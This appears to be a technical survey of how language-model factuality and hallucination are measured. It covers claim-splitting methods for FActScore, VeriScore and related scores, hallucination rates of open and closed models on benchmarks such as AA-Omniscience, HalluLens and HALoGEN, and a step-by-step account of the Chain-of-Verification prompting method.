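The weights also discourage a model from listing every possible answer. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, a normal splitter produces two claims, one of which must be true. Core instead keeps the combined claim because it is less probable than its parts would suggest, and that claim is false.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Core resists manipulation, but they did not compare its scores with human judgements. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4 to 71.3, and it is unclear how much of what it removed was padding. Core also measures how surprising a claim is rather than how important it is, so it would not detect the gap in the biography of Mary I. These weaknesses matter most when developers train a model to maximise the score.

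### How the splitter changes the score

FActScore's unit is the atomic fact, but people and programs divide sentences into facts differently. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. Splitting the sentence into four claims (he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic) gives a score of 50%, because two are true. Splitting it into only "he was a French mathematician" and "he was a philosopher and food critic" gives a score of zero, because both are false.

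Wanner and colleagues applied six methods of splitting text into claims to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The average FActScore changed with the method. To compare the methods, they introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support. Their own method scored highest, at 42.3, compared with about 32 for FActScore's splitter and 20.0 for the lowest-scoring method. The worked examples in their method follow Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things.

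The method with the best DecompScore gave lower FActScores than most of the other methods. Wanner and colleagues argue that its FActScores are more trustworthy because smaller claims make errors easier to locate. However, DecompScore rises with the number of supported claims, even when they overlap. A splitter that kept "Babbage was an English mathematician" and added "Babbage was a mathematician" would gain a point without providing any new information. Wanner and colleagues checked for overlap by reading the splits of only two sentences.

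The effect may be small on ordinary text. When Jiang and colleagues used the Russell-inspired splitter in FActScore, the score for Mistral's ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0 to 53.9, while the score for its trivial biographies fell from 83.0 to 75.9.

Splitters can also add or drop claims. One of the six methods turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every claim that the original sentence does not support. With their own method, this removed only 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography. The filter can't recover claims that the splitter missed. To detect such omissions, *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes a "completeness" score, the probability that the claims together support the original sentence, as estimated by a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

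#### Claims that lose their context

A claim can become impossible to check once it is separated from its sentence. FActScore's splitter extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty without including his name.

*DnDScore* (2024) compares verdicts on the same claims before and after a model restored their missing context. About 19% of the verdicts changed. Around 16% of claims went from false to true and 3% from true to false, so the share of supported claims rose by about 13 percentage points. Some of that rise may be misleading, because the added context often included background that was easy to verify, and a checker might accept a claim just because the background was correct.

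*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. Researchers can test this, whereas earlier work relied on opinion about whether a claim had "enough" context. Restoring context can also make claims less faithful to the original text. *TriQua* (2026) compares several methods for splitting text into claims and reports that VeriScore, the measure by Song and colleagues, produces the claims that stand best on their own, but that the original text supports them less often.

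### True facts that make a false biography

A paragraph can be false even if each fact in it is true on its own. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 2-Chat 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer named Dick Hanley and the death date to another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. The biography describes a person who never existed, yet its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact.

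Min and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing people whose names lead to a single Wikipedia page. Chiang and Lee instead collected 500 names that several people share, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages found by searching for the name and asked for a biography based on them.

The D-FActScore measure first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the group against only that page. All the facts in the Dick Hanley biography form one group, so either the birth date or the death date must count as unsupported.

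Annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama 2-Chat scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama 2-Chat was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing between different people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. In an automatic test on all 500 names, Llama 2-Chat 70B scored only slightly higher than the 13B version.

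Llama's 16-point gap shows that a model given accurate documents can produce a text that has a very high FActScore but is misleading. The gap does not mean that 16% of Llama's facts would be wrong in ordinary use, because Chiang and Lee chose names that are easy to confuse.

D-FActScore handles only mixed-up identities. Chiang and Lee also describe the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other. If the splitter drops the causal link, no later check of the separate facts can find the error. In principle, the completeness score from *DecMetrics* could flag the loss, since the two facts together don't support the original claim.

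### Claims that nobody can check

FActScore relies on people being able to agree on whether the source supports each fact. This is reasonable for biographies, but many answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. One response that Song and colleagues examined compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to "a superhero cape". FActScore and SAFE would treat this as a fact to verify and could lower the score if they found no support for it.

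VeriScore skips opinions, advice and fiction and extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with all the details needed to identify it. A model processes each sentence with up to three sentences before and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore searches Google for each claim, and another model checks whether up to ten search results support it. The final score is F1@K.

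Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts, choosing the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. But to save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its last step, which removes irrelevant claims. The full version might have done better, although they argue that this step also removes claims worth checking.

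VeriScore distinguishes sensibly between kinds of text. It extracted 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence from continuations of recent non-fiction books and only 0.03 from short stories.

A low VeriScore does not necessarily mean that a model makes many false statements. Annotators checked 320 claims against their search results, using three labels:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
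| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or fail to settle it. The search results contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims, or about 6%. The rest might be true or false. For example, the results did not settle whether Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because none of them mentioned both. Longer claims that connect several facts are especially hard to check against search results.

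Song and colleagues used VeriScore to compare 16 models on six types of prompt. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 66.5, and Mixtral 8x22B had the highest among open-weight models, 58.5. These models are now old, but the differences between tasks are still informative. Mistral 7B scored far below GPT-4o on biographies, 30.0 to 56.7, but slightly above it on everyday chatbot requests, 54.8 to 51.5. With only 50 prompts of each type, the difference on chatbot requests could be due to chance, but a biography score alone is still a poor guide to how a model will do on other types of prompt.

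#### A faster version

VeriScore is slow because it handles sentences and claims one at a time. According to *VeriFastScore*, a typical response of 14 sentences contains 23 claims and needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, which take around 100 seconds.

VeriFastScore searches for each sentence instead of each claim, then gives the response and all the search results to a single fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model. This model lists the claims and labels them in one pass. The paper reports that this is 6.6 times faster overall. The average times it gives, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a ratio of about 4.5. (The larger figure may be an average of the ratios for individual responses.)

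The task is difficult without fine-tuning. GPT-4o's scores correlated with VeriScore's at only 0.33, even with three worked examples in the prompt, compared with 0.80 for the fine-tuned model.

### Gaps in the source

A fact can be true and still be missing from the source. Wikipedia's page on the actor Kang Ji-hwan does not mention donations to charity, so Min and colleagues' annotators marked a claim that he had donated as unsupported. They also marked as unsupported a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. The missing mention is much stronger evidence against the film claim than against the donation claim, because Wikipedia usually lists the cast of a well-known film but rarely lists people's donations.

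Sometimes the fact is on a page other than the subject's. The article on the newspaper *Românul* says that Zamfir Arbore worked there, but his own article does not. An annotator missed this, and the automatic version would probably miss it too, because it searches only the subject's page.

A web search covers more than Wikipedia but is harder to control. *FactAlign* (2024), which describes a way of training models to be more factual, uses Wikipedia because it is cheaper than Google Search and keeps the evidence fixed, but notes that it covers less. The choice of source can change the score. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the same ordinary Mistral biographies scored 54.0 with FActScore and Wikipedia but 61.7 with SAFE and web search. SAFE also processes the claims differently, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

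Web pages can also contradict one another, which breaks FActScore's assumption that the source is consistent. This seems uncommon. Of the 320 claims annotated for VeriScore, only 7 had a part that some search results supported and others contradicted.

Min and colleagues checked facts only against English Wikipedia, so a true detail that appears only in the Korean or Romanian edition would count as unsupported. This could make a model look less accurate than it is about people whom English speakers rarely write about. Wanner and colleagues tested only English text, and *VeriFastScore* includes some responses in other languages but does not analyse them separately. Their results are therefore little help in judging how well these measures work in other languages.

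### How reliable are the evaluator models?

All the automatic measures depend on models that make mistakes, as Lage and Ostermann's 2025 tests of open-weight evaluators showed. Chiang and Lee's automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models correctly, but it gave Llama 2-Chat 13B a score of 86.4, 8 points higher than human evaluation did.

*VeriFastScore* checks individual claims in more detail. With the evidence it would have in normal use, its model reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave another 17.6% a different label, and missed 15%. So when both systems found the same claim, their labels differed about one time in five. The paper's first author also reviewed 401 claims from 21 responses by hand and found that none was invented, but that the model had missed claims in 29% of the responses.

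Most of these figures measure agreement with VeriScore, which generated VeriFastScore's training labels. VeriScore's open-weight checker, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, had an F1 of 0.841 against human labels. If VeriScore makes a systematic error, VeriFastScore can learn it and still agree closely with VeriScore.

Newer evaluators may be more accurate, but they make it harder to compare scores over time. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore with GPT-5, whereas Song and colleagues ranked their 16 models using fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 3. A higher VeriScore in the later paper could come from a better model or from a different evaluator.

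### What to report beside the score

Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts per response, which show whether a model got its score by declining to answer or by writing very little. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) similarly concludes that researchers should separately measure faithfulness, factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

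A report should also name the evaluator, the splitter and the source, with the source's date. Without the date, readers can't tell whether an answer counted as supported only because the source was old. This could happen in Huang's example, where a passage names the previous holder of an office. If the score is F1@K, the report should also give K and explain how the researchers chose it.

A full statement of GPT-4's result in the 2023 comparison would include its FActScore of 73.1 on biographies of 500 people, its abstention rate of 11.8%, and its average of 60.8 facts per response. It would also include the scoring method, in which InstructGPT split the text into facts and ChatGPT checked them against passages from a dated copy of English Wikipedia.

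## How often current open models hallucinate

On one hard test of short factual questions, two models from mid-2026 were wrong on many of the questions, GLM-5.2 on 21% and Kimi K3 on about 28%. Their published hallucination rates on the same test are higher, at 28% and 51%, because those rates divide the number of wrong answers by a total smaller than the number of questions.

### One model, three rates

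AA-Omniscience is a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number. Models get no documents or search tools, and are told in the prompt that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A grading model then labels each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

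Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 16 June. The model attempted 47% of the questions, got 25.1% of them all right and had a hallucination rate of 28.1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly, including those it declined. The share of wrong answers among all questions is therefore

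0.281 × (1 − 0.251) = 0.210

Out of every 1,000 questions, GLM-5.2 got about 251 right and 210 wrong, gave a partly correct answer to 9 and declined 530.

| Wrong answers divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 210 / 1,000 | 21% |
| Attempted questions | 210 / 470 | 45% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 210 / 749 | 28% |

The 21% is useful for estimating how often the model will answer such a question wrongly, and the 45% for deciding whether to trust an answer it has already given. The 28% describes how the model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer, which helps in judging whether it declines questions it can't answer.

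### Recent scores on hard short questions

Artificial Analysis ranks models by the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The index uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a penalty of one point for each error. The table lists the open models for which Artificial Analysis published enough figures to work out all three rates.

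| Model | Correct, of all | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 24.2% | 22% | 47% | 29.4% | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 25.1% | 21% | 45% | 28.1% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33% | about 26% | about 44% | 39% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 46% | about 28% | about 37% | 51% | 18 |

(The Kimi figures for attempted questions ignore partly correct answers. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, had not yet released K3's weights when the scores came out, but said that it planned to.)

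K3 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of all questions as K2.6, and when it did answer, it was more likely to be right. Its hallucination rate still rose from 39% to 51%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as a regression. The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. K3 answered far more questions correctly, so a similar number of wrong answers made up a larger share of the remaining questions.

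These rates are higher than most users would see. Artificial Analysis used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, then tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult enough. The questions are all in English. The rates may not be comparable with newer ones, since Artificial Analysis' *kimi k3* page lists version 1.1 of the test.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of SimpleQA's questions, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b to 91%. OpenAI calls this the "hallucination rate", but it divides by all questions, so the figures aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis' rate of the same name. On Artificial Analysis' definition, the two models' rates would be 94% and 98%.

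#### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

SimpleQA has repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and some of its reference answers are wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped doubtful answers and kept 1,000 of the harder questions. They tested one open-weight model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and 12 closed ones. The rates below are calculated from their published scores.

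| | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 96% | 36% | 99% |
| Correct, of all | 33% | 19% | 55% |
| Wrong, of all | 64% | 16% | 44% |
| Wrong, of attempted | 66% | 46% | 44% |
| Wrong, of not correct | 95% | 20% | 98% |
| F1 | 33 | 28 | 56 |
| Correct minus wrong | −31 | +3 | +12 |

F1 here combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. R1 ranks above Claude Opus 4 on F1, largely because it answered more questions, even though it gave about four times as many wrong answers. The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and Opus 4 is well ahead by that method.

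The comparison may also slightly favour R1. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they tended to choose those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower on the new set than on the original, but R1, which was not used in the selection, showed no significant drop.

### HalluLens: short questions, long texts and invented things

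HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, writes new questions for each evaluation, so a model can't have memorised them. It has three parts:

- **Short questions.** A language model writes 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, with equal numbers of pages from ten levels of difficulty. The hallucination rate is the share of *attempted* questions that a model gets wrong. Since the models have presumably all seen Wikipedia, declining counts as a "false refusal".
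- **Long texts.** The tested model answers 250 questions that need at least a paragraph. Evaluator models measure factual precision much as FActScore does, using passages from Wikipedia.
- **Invented things.** The tested model gets requests for information about things that don't exist. Some are scrambled names of species or medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and others are made-up businesses, events and products. The score is the share of requests in which the model treats the thing as real.

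The table shows eight of the ten open models and two of the three closed ones.

| Model | Refused short questions | Wrong, of attempted | Correct, of all | Long-text precision | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
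| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9% | 76.0% | 18.5% | 48.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2% | 68.3% | 25.6% | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9% | 78.1% | 18.4% | 52.8% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |

These models date from 2024, so the differences between the columns now matter more than the scores. Qwen2.5 14B got 78% of its attempted short answers wrong, twice the rate of Llama 3.1 70B, but the two had almost the same precision in long texts. A model writing a paragraph can choose which facts to mention instead of having to supply the particular one a short question requires. Bang and colleagues also left the more obscure half of Wikipedia out of the long-text test because they expected models to decline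 too many of those prompts.

GPT-4o had the most knowledge but accepted invented things as real about as often as Gemma did. A cautious model can do well on the test of invented things with very little knowledge. Refusals for unrelated reasons also improve a model's score. The Gemma models, for example, refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, which lowered their rates of accepting invented things.

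One weakness is that Llama 3.1 models did most of the judging. The 70B version marked the short answers, and the 405B version checked the long ones, including its own. Bang and colleagues report that the 70B judge was correct about 96% of the time, but a model may still be more likely to accept claims it would make itself.

### HALoGEN: rates by type of task

A single model's hallucination rate also varies greatly from task to task. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks. The model should answer in six of the tasks and decline in the other three.

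For each HALoGEN task, a program splits the response into small units and checks them against a suitable source. For example, it searches the Python Package Index for the packages that code imports, and the Semantic Scholar database for scientific references. The hallucination score is the average share of units that fail the check. Because this score excludes abstentions and HALoGEN scores biographies with FActScore's own software, the hallucination score for biographies is 100% minus the FActScore.

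| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing software packages | 5% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Summarising news | 4% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Simplifying a text | 10% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Biographies | 45% | 35% | 33% | 13% |
| Counting and listing | 86% | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| Yes-or-no puzzles | 89% | 87% | 77% | 86% |

Models did well when the prompt contained the facts they needed, as in summaries, and much worse when they had to recall them. The scores for yes-or-no puzzles are harder to interpret because the answer is "yes" to every question about prime numbers and "no" to every question about senators or flight connections, so a model that tends to give one answer can look accurate. The smallest model, RedPajama 3B, had the best score, 39%.

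The models differ more on tasks where they should decline to answer. One such task is a question about a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 almost never accepted the false premise, but Mistral 7B did 68% of the time. Another task is a request for references that support a false claim. Llama 3 70B supplied references in 73% of cases, and 56% of those references failed the check.

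Ravichander and colleagues also looked for the errors in training data. Of 29 non-existent packages that Llama 3 70B imported, 21 appear in C4, a large public collection of web text. Some are names of files in someone's own project, which the model evidently treated as public packages. Meta doesn't publish Llama's training data, so C4 is only a stand-in. OLMo's training data is public, and the researchers found 28 of the 73 non-existent packages that OLMo imported there.

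### Larger models mainly know more

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some small models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had a better Omniscience Index than others of similar or greater size.

OpenAI's two open models are an example of how both can be true. Their model card also reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the models declined every question they did not get right or wrong.

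| Model | Correct, of all | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 77% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 62% | 70% |

The larger model answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the smaller one, so it was wrong less often overall. But when it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one than to decline, compared with the smaller model. On SimpleQA, it did slightly better than the smaller model on every measure, so larger models are not always more likely to guess.

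HalluLens shows the same mixed pattern. Gemma 2 27B answered more questions correctly than the 9B version but accepted invented things as real just as often. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405B model accepted the fewest invented things and the 70B model the most. The 8B model gave wrong answers to only about 8% of all the short questions, compared with 18% for the 70B model and 12% for the 405B model, because it refused to answer so many.

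Size helps more consistently in long texts. Within the Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger models had higher precision. Llama 3 70B declined fewer requests for biographies than the 8B version and made fewer unsupported claims in those it wrote. Accuracy over several paragraphs probably depends more on how much a model has learned about the subject than on whether it stops when it lacks information.

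### How much of a low rate is abstention

Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but refused only 20% of HalluLens's short questions, compared with 52% for the older model. Correct answers rose from 30% to 40% of all questions, but wrong answers rose from 18% to 40%. This suggests that about two-thirds of the extra answers were wrong and that the older model had mostly been right to refuse, though it could probably have answered some of the questions it refused.

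According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by 56 percentage points from Z.ai's GLM-4.7 to its GLM-5, released in February 2026, because GLM-5 abstained more often. The Omniscience Index rose from −36 for GLM-4.7 to −1 for GLM-5.

A model can have a very low hallucination rate even if it knows little. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer. The Omniscience Index has a milder version of this problem, because a program that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

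Abstention can also make a larger model look more accurate. On HALoGEN's biography task, 34% of Llama 2 70B's claims were unsupported, compared with 51% for the 13B version. But the 70B model wrote only 65% of the requested biographies, while the 13B model wrote all of them. The 13B model scores higher on HALoGEN's utility measure, 0.49 to 0.43, because that measure gives no credit for declining a biography.

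In longer answers, a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked models 15 questions about programming projects. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 70B each hallucinated in seven answers, fewer than most of the other models, but scored lower overall because they lost marks, mostly for omissions.

### The effect of reasoning training is unclear

Many recent open models are trained to write out their reasoning before answering. None of the evaluations above shows whether this training changes the hallucination rate, because none compares versions of the same model with and without it on the same test. Haas and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 but not DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training.

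As the HaluEval results suggested, reasoning probably can't supply many missing facts. Haas and colleagues classified only 3.7% of their questions as needing any reasoning, such as working out the time between two dates. On tests like theirs, training a model to reason would matter mainly if it made the model more or less willing to guess, and the available scores are inconclusive on that. In April 2026, three leading open models that all wrote out their reasoning had Omniscience Index scores ranging from −10 to +6, so other differences between models matter a good deal.

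Comparing one model with reasoning on and off would be a partial test. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K2.5 a score of −11 with reasoning on and promised a result with it off. The comparison would measure the effect of using reasoning, not of training for it, because the model's training is the same in both settings.

### Open models compared with closed ones

Closed models clearly outscore open ones on AA-Omniscience. The table shows the scores from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026).

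| Open-weight models | Index | Closed models | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +33 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | +4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | +26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −10 | GPT-5.5 | +20 |

Kimi K3 scored +18 in July, but by September the best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored +44. Much of the gap comes from a difference in knowledge. K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, at 67%. GLM-5.3, released in August, answered 34% correctly, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Open models have still improved quickly, since no model, open or closed, answered more than 39% correctly in the 2025 paper.

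On other tests the gap depends on what the researchers count. Llama 3.1 405B was wrong in 27% of its attempts at HalluLens's short questions, compared with 45% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o answered far more of them correctly and was more precise in long texts. In HALoGEN, GPT-4 made less than half as many unsupported claims in biographies as any open model, but was about level with the best of them on summaries. (Ravichander and colleagues name Llama 3 70B as the best open model. Their own averages put Mixtral ahead of it on the tasks that call for an answer.)

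*RubberDuckBench* found little difference between open and closed models. The best closed model, Grok 4, hallucinated in six of its 15 answers. Each of the three open models did so in seven, but a difference of one answer means nothing with so few questions. OpenAI's o3, also a closed model, hallucinated in ten.

### Long texts by the newest models

A model's factual accuracy on short questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy in long answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones. The HalluLens results for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B suggest that models can rank quite differently on short and long answers.

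In these evaluations, the newest open models have results only on the short tests above. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.5 Pro and both gpt-oss models have no FActScore or comparable long-text result, although one may exist elsewhere. The newest open models with a FActScore in HALoGEN are the two from the Llama 3 family, at 55% (8B) and 65% (70B). The newest open model with a long-text result in HalluLens is Llama 3.3, from December 2024.

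## Chain-of-Verification step by step

Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) is a way of prompting a language model to find and remove errors in its own answers. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft, answers those questions, and rewrites the draft to fit the answers. In the original form, one model does every step without retraining or searching for information. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues developed the method at Meta AI and introduced it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), first released as a preprint in 2023.

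CoVe depends on models being more accurate on short, direct questions than in long answers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, its list included Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, and Michael Bloomberg, who was born in Boston. ChatGPT repeated both errors when they reworded the request, but did better on short questions about individual politicians.

### One query through every prompt

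The paper also uses the New York request to illustrate the method. The steps below apply the "factored" version to that request, which answers each checking question in a separate prompt. The experiments used Llama 65B, an open-weight base model, so each prompt starts with three worked examples of the step. The researchers wrote similar prompts for every task, with examples suited to each.

1. **Draft.** The prompt contains three questions with their answers, then "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York." The model continues with a list that begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. This is an ordinary few-shot answer, and it also serves as the baseline in the experiments.
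2. **Plan.** The prompt contains three examples of a question, an answer and some questions that check the answer. The New York request and the draft follow. The model writes "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and then asks the same about Trump, Bloomberg and the others on the list.
3. **Answer.** A program separates the questions and puts each one in its own prompt, after three examples of short questions with answers. This prompt contains neither the draft nor the original request. The model answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
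4. **Rewrite.** The prompt contains the draft, the words "From another source", and the checking questions with their answers. Three worked examples show a text rewritten to agree with such answers. The model's new list leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg and begins with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. (The illustration shows only the first three names of the draft, so she was presumably further down.)

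The "other source" in the last step is the same model. Calling it another source may make the model more likely to change its draft, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

The model can phrase the checking questions in any way. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" works well because it doesn't mention New York, so the model can't simply agree with its earlier claim. But a question can still carry over part of the draft. Another of the paper's examples, "When did Texas secede from Mexico?", assumes that Texas seceded.

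For biographies, the researchers split the draft into sentences because a whole biography and its worked examples take up too much of Llama 65B's limited context window. For each sentence, the model lists the facts it finds and writes a question next to each. It also rewrites the biography one sentence at a time.

### What the four variants hide

The paper compares four variants, which differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers the checking questions.

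| Variant | Sees the draft while answering | Sees its other answers | Compares each answer with the draft separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-step | No | Yes | No |
| Factored | No | No | No |
| Factor+revise | No | No | Yes |

In the **joint** variant, the model writes the questions and answers in a single pass, with each answer directly after its question. The draft is still in the prompt, and language models tend to repeat text that is already there. If the draft says that Clinton was born in New York, the model may repeat that claim in its answer.

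In the **two-step** variant, the model answers all the questions in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. It can no longer copy from the draft, but an early answer can still influence a later one. If the model has just answered "Boston" for three politicians, it may be more likely to answer "Boston" for a fourth.

The **factored** variant gives each question its own prompt, which removes this influence too. It can also handle more questions, since they don't all have to fit in the same prompt.

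In all three of these variants, the model has to detect any conflict between the draft and the answers while rewriting. **Factor+revise** makes the comparison a separate step. For each fact, the model receives the original claim, the checking question and the new answer, and labels the claim consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. It then repeats the consistent parts, which form the basis of the final text.

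The paper illustrates factor+revise with a question about the main cause of the Mexican–American War. According to the draft, the war lasted from 1846 to 1848 and followed the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and Mexico still considered Texas its own territory despite the state's de facto secession "in the 1835 Texas Revolution". The model's answers confirm the dates of the war and the annexation but give 1836 as the year of secession. The model therefore marks the secession claim as inconsistent, and the final answer ends after mentioning the annexation.

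This example shows a weakness as well as a strength. The Texas Revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence in 1836, so the draft was imprecise at worst. The model removed the whole clause, including the true statement that Mexico still claimed Texas, which is a large part of the answer to the user's question. A more careful revision would have changed the date and kept the rest.

### How many model calls it takes

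Suppose a draft leads to ten checking questions, and the model can plan them all in one call. The number of calls is then:

| Variant | Draft | Plan | Answer | Compare | Rewrite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| Joint | 1 | 1 (plans and answers) | | | 1 | 3 |
| Two-step | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | 4 |
| Factored | 1 | 1 | 10 | | 1 | 13 |
| Factor+revise | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 23 |

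Waiting time grows more slowly than the number of calls. The ten answers don't depend on one another, and neither do the ten comparisons, so a computer with enough capacity can run each set at the same time. When these calls run in parallel, factor+revise takes five successive rounds. Total computation still grows with the number of questions, and the worked examples in each prompt add to it.

For biographies, where the model plans one sentence at a time, Dhuliawala and colleagues give the worst-case number of calls for factor+revise as

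calls = 1 + s + 2f

where s is the number of sentences and f the number of facts. A draft with five sentences and ten facts needs 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 calls. The formula doesn't include a final rewriting call, although the paper's description of the method does.

The researchers conclude that CoVe takes about as much computation as two other methods that look for inconsistencies in a model's output. SelfCheckGPT draws several answers from a model and checks whether they support each sentence. ChatProtect looks for places where a model contradicts itself. With the paper's settings, the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a language model as its checker needs 25 calls for five sentences, and ChatProtect needs up to 46.

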